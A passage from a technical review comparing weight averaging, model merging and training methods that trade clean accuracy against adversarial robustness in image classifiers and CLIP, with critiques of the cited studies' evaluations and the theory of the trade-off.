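Ideally, the robust model's correct predictions under attack would all have margins above this threshold, and its mistakes on clean images would all have margins below it, where the standard model can correct them. MixedNUTS moves the margins closer to this ideal by transforming the robust model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities. The transformation shrinks small margins and enlarges large ones. It has three adjustable parameters, and MixedNUTS tries 512 combinations of them. For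 each combination, it sets β so that 98.5% of the robust model's correct predictions under attack (99% for ImageNet) keep margins above the threshold. It then picks the combination that leaves the fewest mistakes on clean images above the threshold.

The method first attacks 1,000 images, which takes just under three hours for ImageNet on one graphics processor. The search then takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, and changing the balance later requires only another search. Bai and colleagues tested MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100 with a version of AutoAttack they had strengthened to target the mixture. MixedNUTS had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than its robust component and 0.87 points less accuracy under attack. With the same two models, adaptive smoothing gained 9.99 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.95 points under attack.

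These results are far above the chord, which shows the accuracies reachable by choosing randomly between the standard and robust models. Together, the two papers' figures imply that the robust model had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% adversarial accuracy. Even if the standard model classified every clean image correctly, random choice would have to use it for 32% of images to match MixedNUTS's 7.86-point gain in clean accuracy. If the standard model had no robustness, this would lower adversarial accuracy by about 13.5 points, compared with 0.87 for MixedNUTS.

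On ImageNet, MixedNUTS removed 12.1% of the robust model's clean errors and increased its errors under attack by 2.6%. The token soup at β = 0.2 increased errors under attack by 2.9% but removed only 4.1% of the clean errors. The comparison is rough because the attacks and architectures differ, and because the standard model in MixedNUTS was trained on more data than ImageNet alone. Being able to use such models is also one of MixedNUTS's practical advantages, since weight averaging requires networks with the same architecture and compatible weights.

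MixedNUTS still runs two networks, but they can differ in size. If the standard model is much smaller than the robust one, it can add as little as 25% to the robust model's computation. For a user who wants high clean accuracy with little loss of robustness and has the extra computing capacity, output mixing currently looks like a better choice than a soup.

### Training one model for the compromise

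When the desired compromise is known in advance, training a model for it may give better results than averaging. Croce and colleagues tested this for robustness to several norms, using two methods, MAX and SAT. MAX attacks every training image in each norm and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss. SAT picks one of the attacks at random for each batch.

On CIFAR-10, MAX produced a network that resisted ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on 47.2% of images, compared with 42.0% for the best soup. The soup's figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gap is probably real. For pairs of norms, MAX and SAT did about as well as the soups when one norm was ℓ2, and better for ℓ∞ with ℓ1, the two threat models that differ most. Croce and colleagues suggest that the more two attacks differ, the harder it is to preserve robustness to both.

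The soup doesn't save much training in this comparison. Croce and colleagues obtained the MAX and SAT networks by fine-tuning a robust model for 10 epochs, as they did for the soup's ingredients. Each MAX epoch takes longer because it uses several attacks, but a user who wants only one compromise would still gain 5 points for a modest amount of extra training. The soup has an advantage when the user wants many compromises or expects to change the balance later, because each new balance with MAX or SAT requires more training.

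None of these soups contains a standard model. The corresponding test for clean and adversarial accuracy would compare soups with networks trained on an adversarial loss such as TRADES (Zhang et al., 2019), at several settings of the coefficient that balances accuracy against robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues compared their token soups only with co-training that shares all weights, which lost all robustness. Because this baseline is weak, it remains unclear whether their soups would beat a network trained well at an intermediate setting.

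Another option is distillation, which trains a new network to imitate a standard and a robust model together. The new network needs only one pass per image. Bai and colleagues describe one such method's results as impressive but its training as time-consuming.

Training can also set the proportions of a soup. In *Adversarial Learned Soups*, an MIT master's thesis, Huang (2023) fine-tuned adversarially trained models, averaged their weights and then used adversarial training to adjust each model's share. The averages improved the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy, and in some cases the learned shares gave a more robust model than a grid search did. A grid can easily miss the best soup. In the token soups, for example, most of the adversarial accuracy disappears between β = 0.4 and β = 0.6, a single step on Croce and colleagues' grid. However, Huang averaged only adversarially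 trained models, so the gains may not carry over to a pair that includes a standard model.

### Soups chosen separately for each test set

The highest mean in either ImageNet study, 64.24%, comes from Croce and colleagues, who used a different soup for each dataset. A fair comparison would therefore also allow a different unaveraged model for each dataset. Choosing the better of the standard and robust models for each one gives a mean of 61.15%, about 3 points lower.

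Adding the Masked Autoencoder, AdvProp and Pyramid-AT to the options raises the mean to 63.53%, only 0.7 points below the soups. Without Conflict Stimuli, these five models would average 64.11% and the soups 63.84%. This comparison slightly favours the five models, because they were selected by their scores on the full test sets. They also require five long training runs, while the soups came from one robust model and its fine-tuned copies. Soups therefore provide a varied set of models with less training, but the models themselves are not clearly better than those from other training methods.

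Croce and colleagues write that soups were almost 8% better than the closest competitor on strong shifts such as R and Conflict Stimuli. The lead was that large only on Conflict Stimuli, and on R it was 0.6 points.

These scores may also be less trustworthy because the soups may have been tested on some of the images used to choose them. Croce and colleagues describe the test images as "unseen" in their conference slides, but in the paper's appendix they specify the entire dataset, which includes the images used in the search. This hardly matters for most datasets, because the 1,000 search images are a small part of the total. Apart from Conflict Stimuli, the overlap is largest on ImageNet-A, where the search images make up about 13% of the 7,500 images.

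Selection probably inflates the soup's lead somewhat on Conflict Stimuli, where the overlap is complete. But the second- and third-best soups scored 66.95% and 66.88%, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky candidate. The standard error is also only 1.3 points, so selection is unlikely to account for the whole lead.

### Robustness to attacks and shifts together

A soup of a standard and a robust model is most attractive if it can resist attacks and handle natural shifts at the same time. Rebuffi and colleagues didn't combine these two measures, but their results for the same token soups make it possible. In the next table, random choice has the same adversarial accuracy as the soup, and the last three columns give the soup's lead on shifted images:

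| β | Adversarial accuracy | Lead on the mean of eight sets (points) | Lead on A (points) | Lead on C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.79% | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| 0.3 | 48.88% | +0.8 | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.91% | +1.1 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
| 0.5 | 33.01% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| 0.6 | 11.65% | +0.1 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.16% | 0.0 | −3.6 | −0.1 |

Up to β = 0.5, soups are more accurate on shifted images than random choice with the same adversarial accuracy. This includes ImageNet-A, where the equal soup was less accurate than random choice that used the two modes equally often. The equal soup has higher adversarial accuracy than that even split, so random choice has to use the robust mode more often to match it, which lowers its accuracy on ImageNet-A. At β = 0.6 and above, soups are no more accurate than random choice on average and are clearly less accurate on ImageNet-A.

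The largest lead on the mean is only about one point, while the lead in adversarial accuracy at equal clean accuracy is up to 14 points. An attack stronger than PGD could reduce these leads. The ensembles would probably do better than the soups on this joint test because they have higher accuracy under shift and a better trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy. Confirming this would require the ensembles' adversarial accuracy at each β, which appears only in a plot.

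Croce and colleagues give no adversarial accuracy for any four-model soup chosen on shifted images. It could be very low, since choosing soups only by shift accuracy does not select for robustness. For example, the token soup with the best mean has 0.06% adversarial accuracy. The single soup's 82.49% clean accuracy is also higher than that of any standard-robust soup in their plot of clean and adversarial accuracy, where soups with about 81% clean accuracy had only about 10% adversarial accuracy. However, the single soup's standard ingredient was fine-tuned for much longer than the copies in that plot, which may have improved the trade-off.

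The soups chosen for Conflict Stimuli, by contrast, subtract part of the change made by standard training, which might preserve adversarial robustness or even increase it. Attacking the few hundred candidates that Croce and colleagues scored on shifted images would settle both cases and show which soups lie on the joint frontier. Neither study attacked the shifted images, so their adversarial accuracies apply only to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

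## Averaging selected weights and averaging during training

The soups so far used a single mixing weight β for everything they averaged. In principle, every weight in the network can have its own. If j numbers the weights, the general form of a two-model soup is

$$\theta_j=\beta_j\,\theta_{\text{standard},j}+(1-\beta_j)\,\theta_{\text{robust},j}$$

If all the β_j are equal, this is an ordinary soup. If β_j is 0 in some layers and 1 in the others, the result is the standard model with some layers replaced by those of the robust one. Searching over millions of mixing coefficients is infeasible, so a method of this kind needs a rule for choosing which weights to change. Such a rule helps only if the conflict between clean and adversarial accuracy is stronger in some weights than in others.

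### Fine-tuning the layer that matters least

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, start with a robust network and change only one layer. Their method, RiFT, first gives each layer i a score for how critical it is to robustness:

$$C_i=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le 0.1\,\|\theta^{(i)}\|}R(\theta+\Delta)-R(\theta)$$

Here R is the adversarial loss, θ^(i) contains the weights of layer i, and Δ is a change to that layer alone, with an ℓ2 norm at most a tenth of that of the layer's weights. A high score means that a small change to the layer can greatly increase the adversarial loss. An exact calculation would need new attacks for every change of the weights. RiFT saves time by attacking the images once with PGD, then adjusting the layer's weights over ten steps to raise the loss on those perturbed images.

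The scores vary widely from layer to layer. In a ResNet18 (a small residual network) trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer in the second of its four stages raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered adversarial accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to one layer in the last stage raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered adversarial accuracy by 53.03 points, nearly all the robustness the network had.

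RiFT then fine-tunes the lowest-scoring layer on clean images for 10 epochs and freezes the rest. It interpolates between the original network and the fine-tuned one, which differ only in that layer. RiFT tries values of β, the share of the fine-tuned network, in steps of 0.05 and keeps the one with the highest clean accuracy, provided that adversarial accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original. The chosen β is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

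Zhu and colleagues tested RiFT on three residual networks, with ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255. The corrupted test sets apply the same 15 types of corruption as ImageNet-C to smaller images. The table gives the average change across the three networks, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Adversarial accuracy (10-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.21 | +1.49 | +0.02 |
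| CIFAR-100 | +2.02 | +1.81 | +0.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +1.87 | +1.75 | +0.08 |

The ResNet18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.46% to 83.44%, and its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 73.56% to 75.69%. The two gains are about equal on all three datasets, so the network probably became better at classifying images in general rather than more resistant to corruption.

RiFT closes only a small part of the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and standard models. The largest of the three networks reaches about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 87.41% with adversarial training. RiFT raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 87.89%, closing about 6% of the gap. It also raised the clean accuracy of networks trained with four other adversarial methods, by 0.33 points (TRADES on CIFAR-10) to 2.80 points (SCORE on CIFAR-100).

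Adversarial accuracy stays constant partly because the selection rule rejects any β that lowers it noticeably. Zhu and colleagues chose both the fine-tuned weights and β by their accuracy on test images. This selection is unlikely to explain gains of about 2 points in clean accuracy, but it makes the comparison of adversarial accuracy less convincing. They also used only 10-step PGD, and a stronger attack might reveal some loss of adversarial accuracy.

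Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It states that fine-tuning a layer can't raise the adversarial loss by more than C_i, which follows directly from the definition of C_i as a maximum. The bound holds only while the weights stay within the 10% limit, which RiFT does not enforce. The computed C_i can also be too low, because the attacks don't adapt to the changed weights.

To see whether the choice of layer matters, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of the same ResNet18:

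| Fine-tuned part | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 73.56% | 53.63% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 75.69% | 53.65% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 75.42% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 75.16% | 52.75% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 75.48% | 52.66% |

Clean accuracy rises by almost the same amount whichever part of the network is fine-tuned. The choice of layer affects only whether the network also loses about one point of adversarial accuracy. That difference may be overstated, because the row for the least critical layer shows the interpolated result, while the last three rows show a larger loss of robustness than the selection rule would allow. A plot of the full interpolation paths gives a fairer comparison, and there too only fine-tuning the least critical layer preserved robustness. On CIFAR-100, however, fine-tuning a highly critical layer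 could also improve both clean and adversarial accuracy.

Fine-tuning more layers did not help. With the two least critical layers, clean accuracy stayed at 83.41% and adversarial accuracy fell to 52.47%. With five, clean accuracy rose only to 83.70%. RiFT scores each layer while holding the others fixed, so changing two layers together may do harm even if changing either one alone does not.

### Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP as the robust model

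Work on CLIP reverses the order of training that Croce and colleagues recommend. It starts with CLIP, which is already a capable standard model, and adversarially fine-tunes a copy of its image encoder to make it robust. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three such models: TeCoA, TGA and FARE, the last of which needs no labels. Each was trained for two epochs on attacked ImageNet images with ε = 4/255.

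Short adversarial fine-tuning can make a standard model robust when that model is CLIP, but it lowers clean accuracy by 13 to 20 points. The original CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on clean images, averaged over 16 datasets ranging from pets and cars to satellite images, is 69.8%, compared with 56.3% for TGA, 56.2% for FARE and 49.6% for TeCoA. The fine-tuned copies all start from the original CLIP's weights, so averaging their weights with each other or with the original is an obvious way to recover some of the lost accuracy.

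### Masking the weights that conflict

In *Tug-of-War No More*, Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026) average the weights of a CLIP model fine-tuned on clean images with those of one fine-tuned on attacked images. They report that plain merging gives a "near-linear trade-off" because it treats all weights alike. Their method, PISTOLE, sets a separate mixing proportion for each weight. Papernotes' summary of the study, also titled *Tug-of-War No More*, describes the calculation and its results.

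PISTOLE works with two task vectors, the changes that each kind of fine-tuning made to the original CLIP weights θ₀. It multiplies them, weight by weight, by masks with values between 0 and 1:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\beta\,M_{\text{standard}}\odot(\theta_{\text{standard}}-\theta_0)+(1-\beta)\,M_{\text{robust}}\odot(\theta_{\text{robust}}-\theta_0)$$

If every mask value is 1, θ₀ cancels and the expression becomes βθ_standard + (1 − β)θ_robust, so plain merging with these shares gives the same two-model soup as before.

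Each mask depends on the gradient of the other objective:

$$M_{\text{standard}}=(1-g_{\text{robust}})^{\kappa},\qquad M_{\text{robust}}=(1-g_{\text{standard}})^{\kappa}$$

The number g_robust measures how sensitive the adversarial loss is to a weight, scaled so that the most sensitive weight in each layer has the value 1. If a weight has g_robust = 0.75, PISTOLE keeps a quarter of the change that standard fine-tuning made to it when κ = 1, and a sixteenth when κ = 2. The standard model can therefore contribute most where the adversarial loss is least sensitive, and the same rule limits the robust model where the clean loss is sensitive. Where both masks suppress the changes, weights stay close to their original CLIP values.

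Two refinements make the masks less dependent on gradients at a single point, without retraining the models. The first moves each model's weights a few steps in the direction that raises its loss and sums the gradients along the way. The second gives more influence to predictions whose confidence changes most when the weights change slightly.

The results below are averages over 14 datasets for a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, under AutoAttack with ε = 2/255. PMG is another adversarial fine-tuning method and supplies the robust model for the merger. The merged models in the last row use β = 0.2:

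| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 61.56% | 43.26% |
| TGA | 62.11% | 45.19% |
| FARE | 65.50% | 42.97% |
| PMG | 64.46% | 45.74% |
| Plain merging | 66.57% | 44.54% |
| PISTOLE, simple masks | 67.78% | 45.69% |
| PISTOLE, both refinements | 69.24% | 47.65% |

Compared with PMG, plain merging raises clean accuracy by 2.1 points but lowers adversarial accuracy by 1.2 points, while PISTOLE raises them by 4.8 and 1.9 points, respectively. Papernotes reports a robustness gain of about 5.8% over the strongest competitor, which doesn't match these figures.

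Plain merging also does better here than "near-linear" suggests, if that means the trade-off follows the chord, the straight line between the two models' results. Choosing between the models at random would already achieve any point on the chord. Suppose the standard model has no adversarial robustness, as is usual. Even if it classified every clean image correctly, the chord from PMG would reach only 43.0% adversarial accuracy at plain merging's 66.57% clean accuracy. If the standard model had 75% clean accuracy, the chord would be at 36.6%, eight points below plain merging. If the PMG model in the table is the one that was merged, the trade-off can't follow the chord all the way, though it may be nearly linear over part of the range.

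In an ablation, PISTOLE achieved about two thirds of its improvement over plain merging without a separate standard model. The sum of clean and adversarial accuracy was 111.11 for plain merging, 116.89 for the full method, and 114.93 when the original CLIP replaced the model fine-tuned on clean images. In that last case the standard task vector is zero, so the method only shrinks the changes that adversarial fine-tuning made, some more than others.

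PISTOLE has at least six settings, including κ and the number and size of the steps, while a plain soup has one. Its theoretical result, that the masks reduce interference between the two objectives to first order, applies only to small changes to the weights. The summary includes no results for natural shifts. The 14 datasets test whether CLIP still recognises many kinds of objects, not whether it recognises the same objects under changed conditions.

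### Where CLIP's robustness is located

PISTOLE applies its masks across the whole encoder, but Nie and colleagues argue that robustness comes mainly from the encoder's first layers. They replaced the parts of standard CLIP one by one, starting at the input, with those of the adversarially fine-tuned FARE model. In terms of the general soup, replacing the first layers sets β_j to 0 in those layers and leaves it at 1 in the rest.

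On Caltech256, a dataset of object photographs, standard CLIP had 0% adversarial accuracy at ε = 4/255. Replacing only the embedding layer, which converts image patches into tokens, raised this to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block, which mixes information between tokens, raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little.

The effect on clean accuracy depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, which FARE had used for fine-tuning, replacing the early layers raised adversarial accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, both accuracies declined gradually as the replacement reached deeper layers. Nie and colleagues interpret the first pattern as the real trade-off and the second as overfitting to ImageNet. If they are right, CLIP loses some clean accuracy in adversarial fine-tuning without becoming more robust, and merging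 could recover that accuracy by restoring the deeper layers.

In FARE's early layers, the embedding filters amplify low frequencies and weaken high ones, which agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes networks ignore fine detail. The first attention part seems to hardly respond to the image. Nie and colleagues compared its output for a plain white picture with its output for 500 random images, and the average cosine similarity was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in the standard CLIP.

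R-Adapt uses this to imitate both effects without changing CLIP's weights. It blurs the image to remove high frequencies, and it partly or wholly replaces the output of the first attention module with a fixed set of numbers, called the anchor. The anchor can come from feeding a white image to the standard CLIP or to a robust one. In R-Adapt⁺, the anchor is trained on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images. R-Adapt⁺ replaces the attention output with 0.8 times the anchor plus 0.2 times the original output, so it mixes activations rather than weights.

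Over the 16 datasets, R-Adapt⁺ has 67.0% clean accuracy, 10.8 points more than FARE. Losses relative to the standard CLIP vary by dataset, and a version with both parts lost 1 point of clean accuracy on Caltech256, 9 on satellite images and 10 on photographs of food. Nie and colleagues report 57.2% adversarial accuracy for R-Adapt⁺ under AutoAttack and 52.8% for FARE, but both figures come from only one of AutoAttack's four components, a form of AutoPGD. Under plain PGD, R-Adapt⁺ has 53.5% and FARE has 53.7%, so R-Adapt⁺ has no clear lead in robustness.

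There are strong signs that all these adversarial accuracies are too high:

- On ImageNet, R-Adapt⁺ supposedly keeps 64.0% accuracy at ε = 4/255. This would make a frozen CLIP with a blur and an anchor more robust than the best of the 30 adversarially trained models in Bunzel's comparison, at 62.12%.
- FARE loses only 3.4 points under the 4/255 attack. In the PISTOLE comparison it loses 22.5 points under an attack half as large. The datasets and training limits differ, but that is unlikely to account for such a gap.
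- Plain PGD lowered the training-free version of R-Adapt to 39.2%, while the AutoPGD attack, which is normally at least as strong, left it at 48.4%.

A blur also shouldn't stop an attacker who knows about it and perturbs low frequencies instead. The layer-replacement experiment probably used the same weak attack, so its 55.0% and 80.7% are loose upper limits. The early layers may still contribute more to robustness than the later ones, but an attack that fails against blurred inputs could make any filter at the network's input look like the source of robustness. The obvious next step is to repeat the replacement with stronger attacks.

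If the result holds, it suggests a simple soup that Nie and colleagues did not try, which would interpolate only the embedding layer and the first attention part and keep the standard CLIP's deeper layers. This soup would take no extra compute to run and would still have a single β to adjust.

### Averaging while the models are still training

The preceding methods leave training alone or add a little at the end. Another approach is to average throughout training so that the models never drift too far apart. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train several networks of the same design at once and repeatedly mix their weights. One learner sees clean images and another sees images under ℓ∞ attack. This pair is called Generalist-D. Generalist-T adds a third learner for ℓ2 attacks. (Another version of Generalist-D pairs the two attacked learners and has no clean one.)

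At every training step, each learner updates its own weights. A separate global network then moves slightly towards their weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{global}}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{global}}+0.001\sum_i\gamma_i\,\theta_i,\qquad\sum_i\gamma_i=1$$

Learner i's share is γ_i. The learners train separately for the first 75 of 120 epochs. Every five epochs after that, they all restart from the global weights and specialise again. At the end, the user keeps only the global network, which is no larger than an ordinary model.

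With Generalist-T, restarting every epoch gave the learners too little time to specialise and lowered clean accuracy, while restarting every seven epochs was slightly worse than every five. By default, the ℓ∞ learner's share stays at 1 for most of the schedule, then falls to 0 as the other two learners take over equally. The first restart therefore probably gives the clean learner weights close to those of an adversarially trained network. This resembles the recipe of Croce and colleagues, who also turned copies of a robust model into the models they averaged with it.

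For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report these accuracies. The attacks are AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted images at the highest severity:

| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% | 75.20% |
| Equal clean and adversarial losses | 87.34% | 40.06% | 54.97% | 75.21% |
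| TRADES, coefficient 1 | 87.88% | 40.32% | 58.01% | 75.12% |
| Generalist-D (clean and ℓ∞) | 89.09% | 46.07% | 58.11% | 77.67% |
| Generalist-T | 88.03% | 43.23% | 63.40% | 77.76% |

Generalist-D beats all three ordinary methods on every measure. Generalist-T is slightly less robust than adversarial training under ℓ∞ attacks but much more robust under ℓ2 attacks.

Generalist-T gains 2.6 points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, less than its 3.7-point gain in clean accuracy. Higher clean accuracy doesn't automatically carry over to corrupted images, since TRADES nearly matches Generalist-T on clean images but shows no gain on corrupted ones. Generalist-T's gain may therefore not come simply from better classification in general, unlike RiFT's. Wang and colleagues credit the third learner with making the global network more resistant to unfamiliar changes, but it adds only 0.09 points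 on CIFAR-10-C and about half a point on CIFAR-100-C, which is close to the variation between runs that they allow for.

The advantage persists in a larger network but shrinks on ImageNet. A wider residual network trained with Generalist-D reached 91.03% clean and 52.91% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.32% and 46.11% with adversarial training. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48% and adversarial accuracy from 34.96% to 35.88%.

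These comparisons come closer than the soup studies to testing averaging against joint training, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from training the learners separately. The global network is also an average over roughly the last thousand training steps, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that averaging over time improves both clean and robust accuracy. A fair test would apply the same running average to a network trained on both losses together, and would run TRADES with a range of coefficients.

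The theory behind Generalist gives little reason to expect averaging to work. One theorem bounds the global network's error if each learner does well on its own task, but it assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights. If it were, the average of two perfect networks would also be perfect. This fails even for very small networks, such as the two-unit networks that each compute x but whose average outputs zero.

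Unlike a soup, Generalist produces a single compromise. The mixed weights feed back into each learner's training, so someone who wants a different balance has to train again with different shares.

### Averaging successive epochs of one run

A running average can help even when there is only one model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, observed that adversarial accuracy swings up and down early in adversarial training. Later it declines on test images while training accuracy continues to rise. Their method, PIAT, mixes the weights from before and after each epoch and continues training from the mixture:

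$$\tilde\theta=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{before}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

The share λ of the earlier weights grows during training. At λ = 0.9, the network keeps only a tenth of the change from that epoch. Stochastic weight averaging, an older technique, computes a separate average and doesn't train from it.

Liu and colleagues studied the swings on an artificial dataset with two classes of points arranged in concentric circles. In the epochs where robustness dropped, the boundary between the classes moved sharply under ordinary adversarial training but more gradually under PIAT. They also proved that, for small changes, the mixture's predictions differ from the earlier network's by only a fraction 1 − λ of the full change. This explains why training becomes steadier but not why the steadier network should be more accurate. On CIFAR-10, PIAT reduced both the swings and the late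 decline and reached higher adversarial accuracy than the methods they compared it with. The complete method also adds a loss term that aligns the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, so averaging may not account for all of the improvement.

PIAT averages only adversarially trained networks, taken from nearby points in one run. Because none of them is a standard model, changing λ affects how training proceeds but doesn't produce a range of finished models from robust to standard. PIAT is relevant to Generalist because averaging over time can raise robustness without separate clean and attacked learners.

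### Whether a few weights hold the conflict

Clean and adversarial accuracy conflict more in some weights than in others, which is why choosing weights carefully can help. The strongest evidence is PISTOLE, whose masks improved both accuracies by about 3 points over plain merging of the same two models. Dong and colleagues also found, according to Papernotes, that the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses agree only moderately, and less as attacks grow stronger. Some changes to the weights therefore help both objectives, while others help one at the expense of the other.

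However, the masks shrink changes throughout the encoder by varying amounts, so they don't show that only a few weights conflict. Part of the benefit could also come from moving back towards the original CLIP. Shrinking the changes to randomly chosen weights by the same amounts would separate this effect from the benefit of reducing conflicts.

In RiFT's ResNet18, the most critical layer was in the last stage, while Nie and colleagues used layer replacement to trace CLIP's robustness to the first layers. The two experiments use different architectures and also measure different things. RiFT measures how much damage a small change to a layer can do, while layer replacement measures how much robustness a transferred layer provides. A harmful change near the output can ruin a network's predictions on all images, attacked or not. Zhu and colleagues don't report how their worst-case changes affected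 clean accuracy, so a high criticality score may identify a fragile layer rather than one where the two objectives conflict.

RiFT shows that a robust network has some room to improve on clean images with little or no loss of robustness. That room appears small, since changing five layers instead of one added only 0.26 points of clean accuracy and lowered adversarial accuracy by 1.3 points. The token soups move between a standard and a robust mode by changing only 768 weights, but those networks were trained from the start to keep the difference in those weights. A small set of weights can therefore control the balance between the two modes if the network is trained that way, but two models trained separately may not have such a set.

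The results suggest that the conflict between clean and adversarial accuracy varies across the weights, rather than being uniform or confined to a few layers. To measure this more directly, one could take a standard and a robust model with a common starting point, vary β in one layer at a time, and record clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy under a strong attack. Layers where β raises clean accuracy without lowering adversarial accuracy would be safe to take from the standard model, and the conflict would lie in the remaining layers.

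## Whether interpolation shows the trade-off is geometric or fundamental

Interpolating between the weights of a standard and a robust model gives a smooth range of networks, which suggests that clean and adversarial accuracy may conflict only because of where training leaves each model in weight space. If so, other weights could improve both, and averaging might help find them. Alternatively, the conflict could follow from the images and the attack, regardless of the weights. The published results on model soups fit both explanations.

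### Defining the two claims

Let A(f) be the clean accuracy of a classifier f and R(f) its adversarial accuracy. For a set of classifiers F, the highest adversarial accuracy available at a clean accuracy of at least a is

$$R_F(a)=\max\{R(f):\ f\in F,\ A(f)\ge a\}$$

Both claims concern a pair of targets, a for clean accuracy and b for adversarial accuracy:

- The trade-off is *fundamental* at these targets if no classifier reaches both, or if no method can learn such a classifier from the available data.
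- The trade-off is *geometric* if some setting of the network's weights reaches both, and averaging or further training can get there from the existing models.

Another possibility is that the network is too small to represent a classifier that reaches both targets, even if one exists. Nakkiran proposed this explanation in 2019, according to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026).

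Rebuffi and colleagues' separately trained ViT-B/16 networks reach 82.64% clean accuracy with standard training and 56.19% adversarial accuracy with adversarial training. None of their token soups reaches both figures. The robust mode has only 78.25% clean accuracy and 52.19% adversarial accuracy, and moving towards the clean mode lowers adversarial accuracy further.

Soups are a small subset of the networks an architecture allows, and those networks are a subset of all classifiers. Therefore

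$$R_{\text{soups}}(a)\le R_{\text{network}}(a)\le R_{\text{all}}(a)$$

A single soup that reached both targets would prove that the trade-off isn't fundamental at those targets. If no such soup is found, a network away from the line between the two models might still reach both.

### A problem in which accurate classifiers are always fragile

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem with a trade-off that no classifier can avoid. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

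$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

Each weak feature is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean η or −η, depending on the label. If η is small, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance. But the average of all d weak features has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. With η = 3/√d, the mean of this average is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature alone gives the correct label 95% of the time if p = 0.95.

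An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η can move the mean of every weak feature from η to −η, which makes these features look exactly like those of the other class. With 10,000 weak features, the attacker needs to change each one by only 0.06. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has limited adversarial accuracy:

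$$R(f)\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The factor comes from inputs whose weak features look like class +1 but whose strong feature is −1. They make up 5% of unmodified inputs from class +1 and 95% of attacked inputs from class −1. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so if it labels more of these inputs −1, it gains at most 19 points of adversarial accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses.

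A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. The trade-off is over the last few points of clean accuracy, and more training data can't remove it, because even the most accurate possible classifier has low adversarial accuracy.

The theorem proves that a fundamental trade-off can exist, but not that photographs have one. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark. Even if one does, networks might get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when adversarial training stops them from using those features.

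### Distances between classes in real images

Whether real images resemble this problem depends partly on how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes. They did this for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, street-view house numbers (SVHN) and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1:

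| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances are greater than 2ε, so an attacker can't turn images from two different classes into the same image. For Restricted ImageNet, this would still hold at the larger limit of 4/255 (about 0.016) that the soup studies used.

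Yang and colleagues then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, it calculates the score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big)$$

where 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all possible images of class i, and it chooses the class with the lowest score. An unmodified image has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. A perturbation of size r changes each score by at most 1. For any smaller perturbation, the correct class keeps the lowest score.

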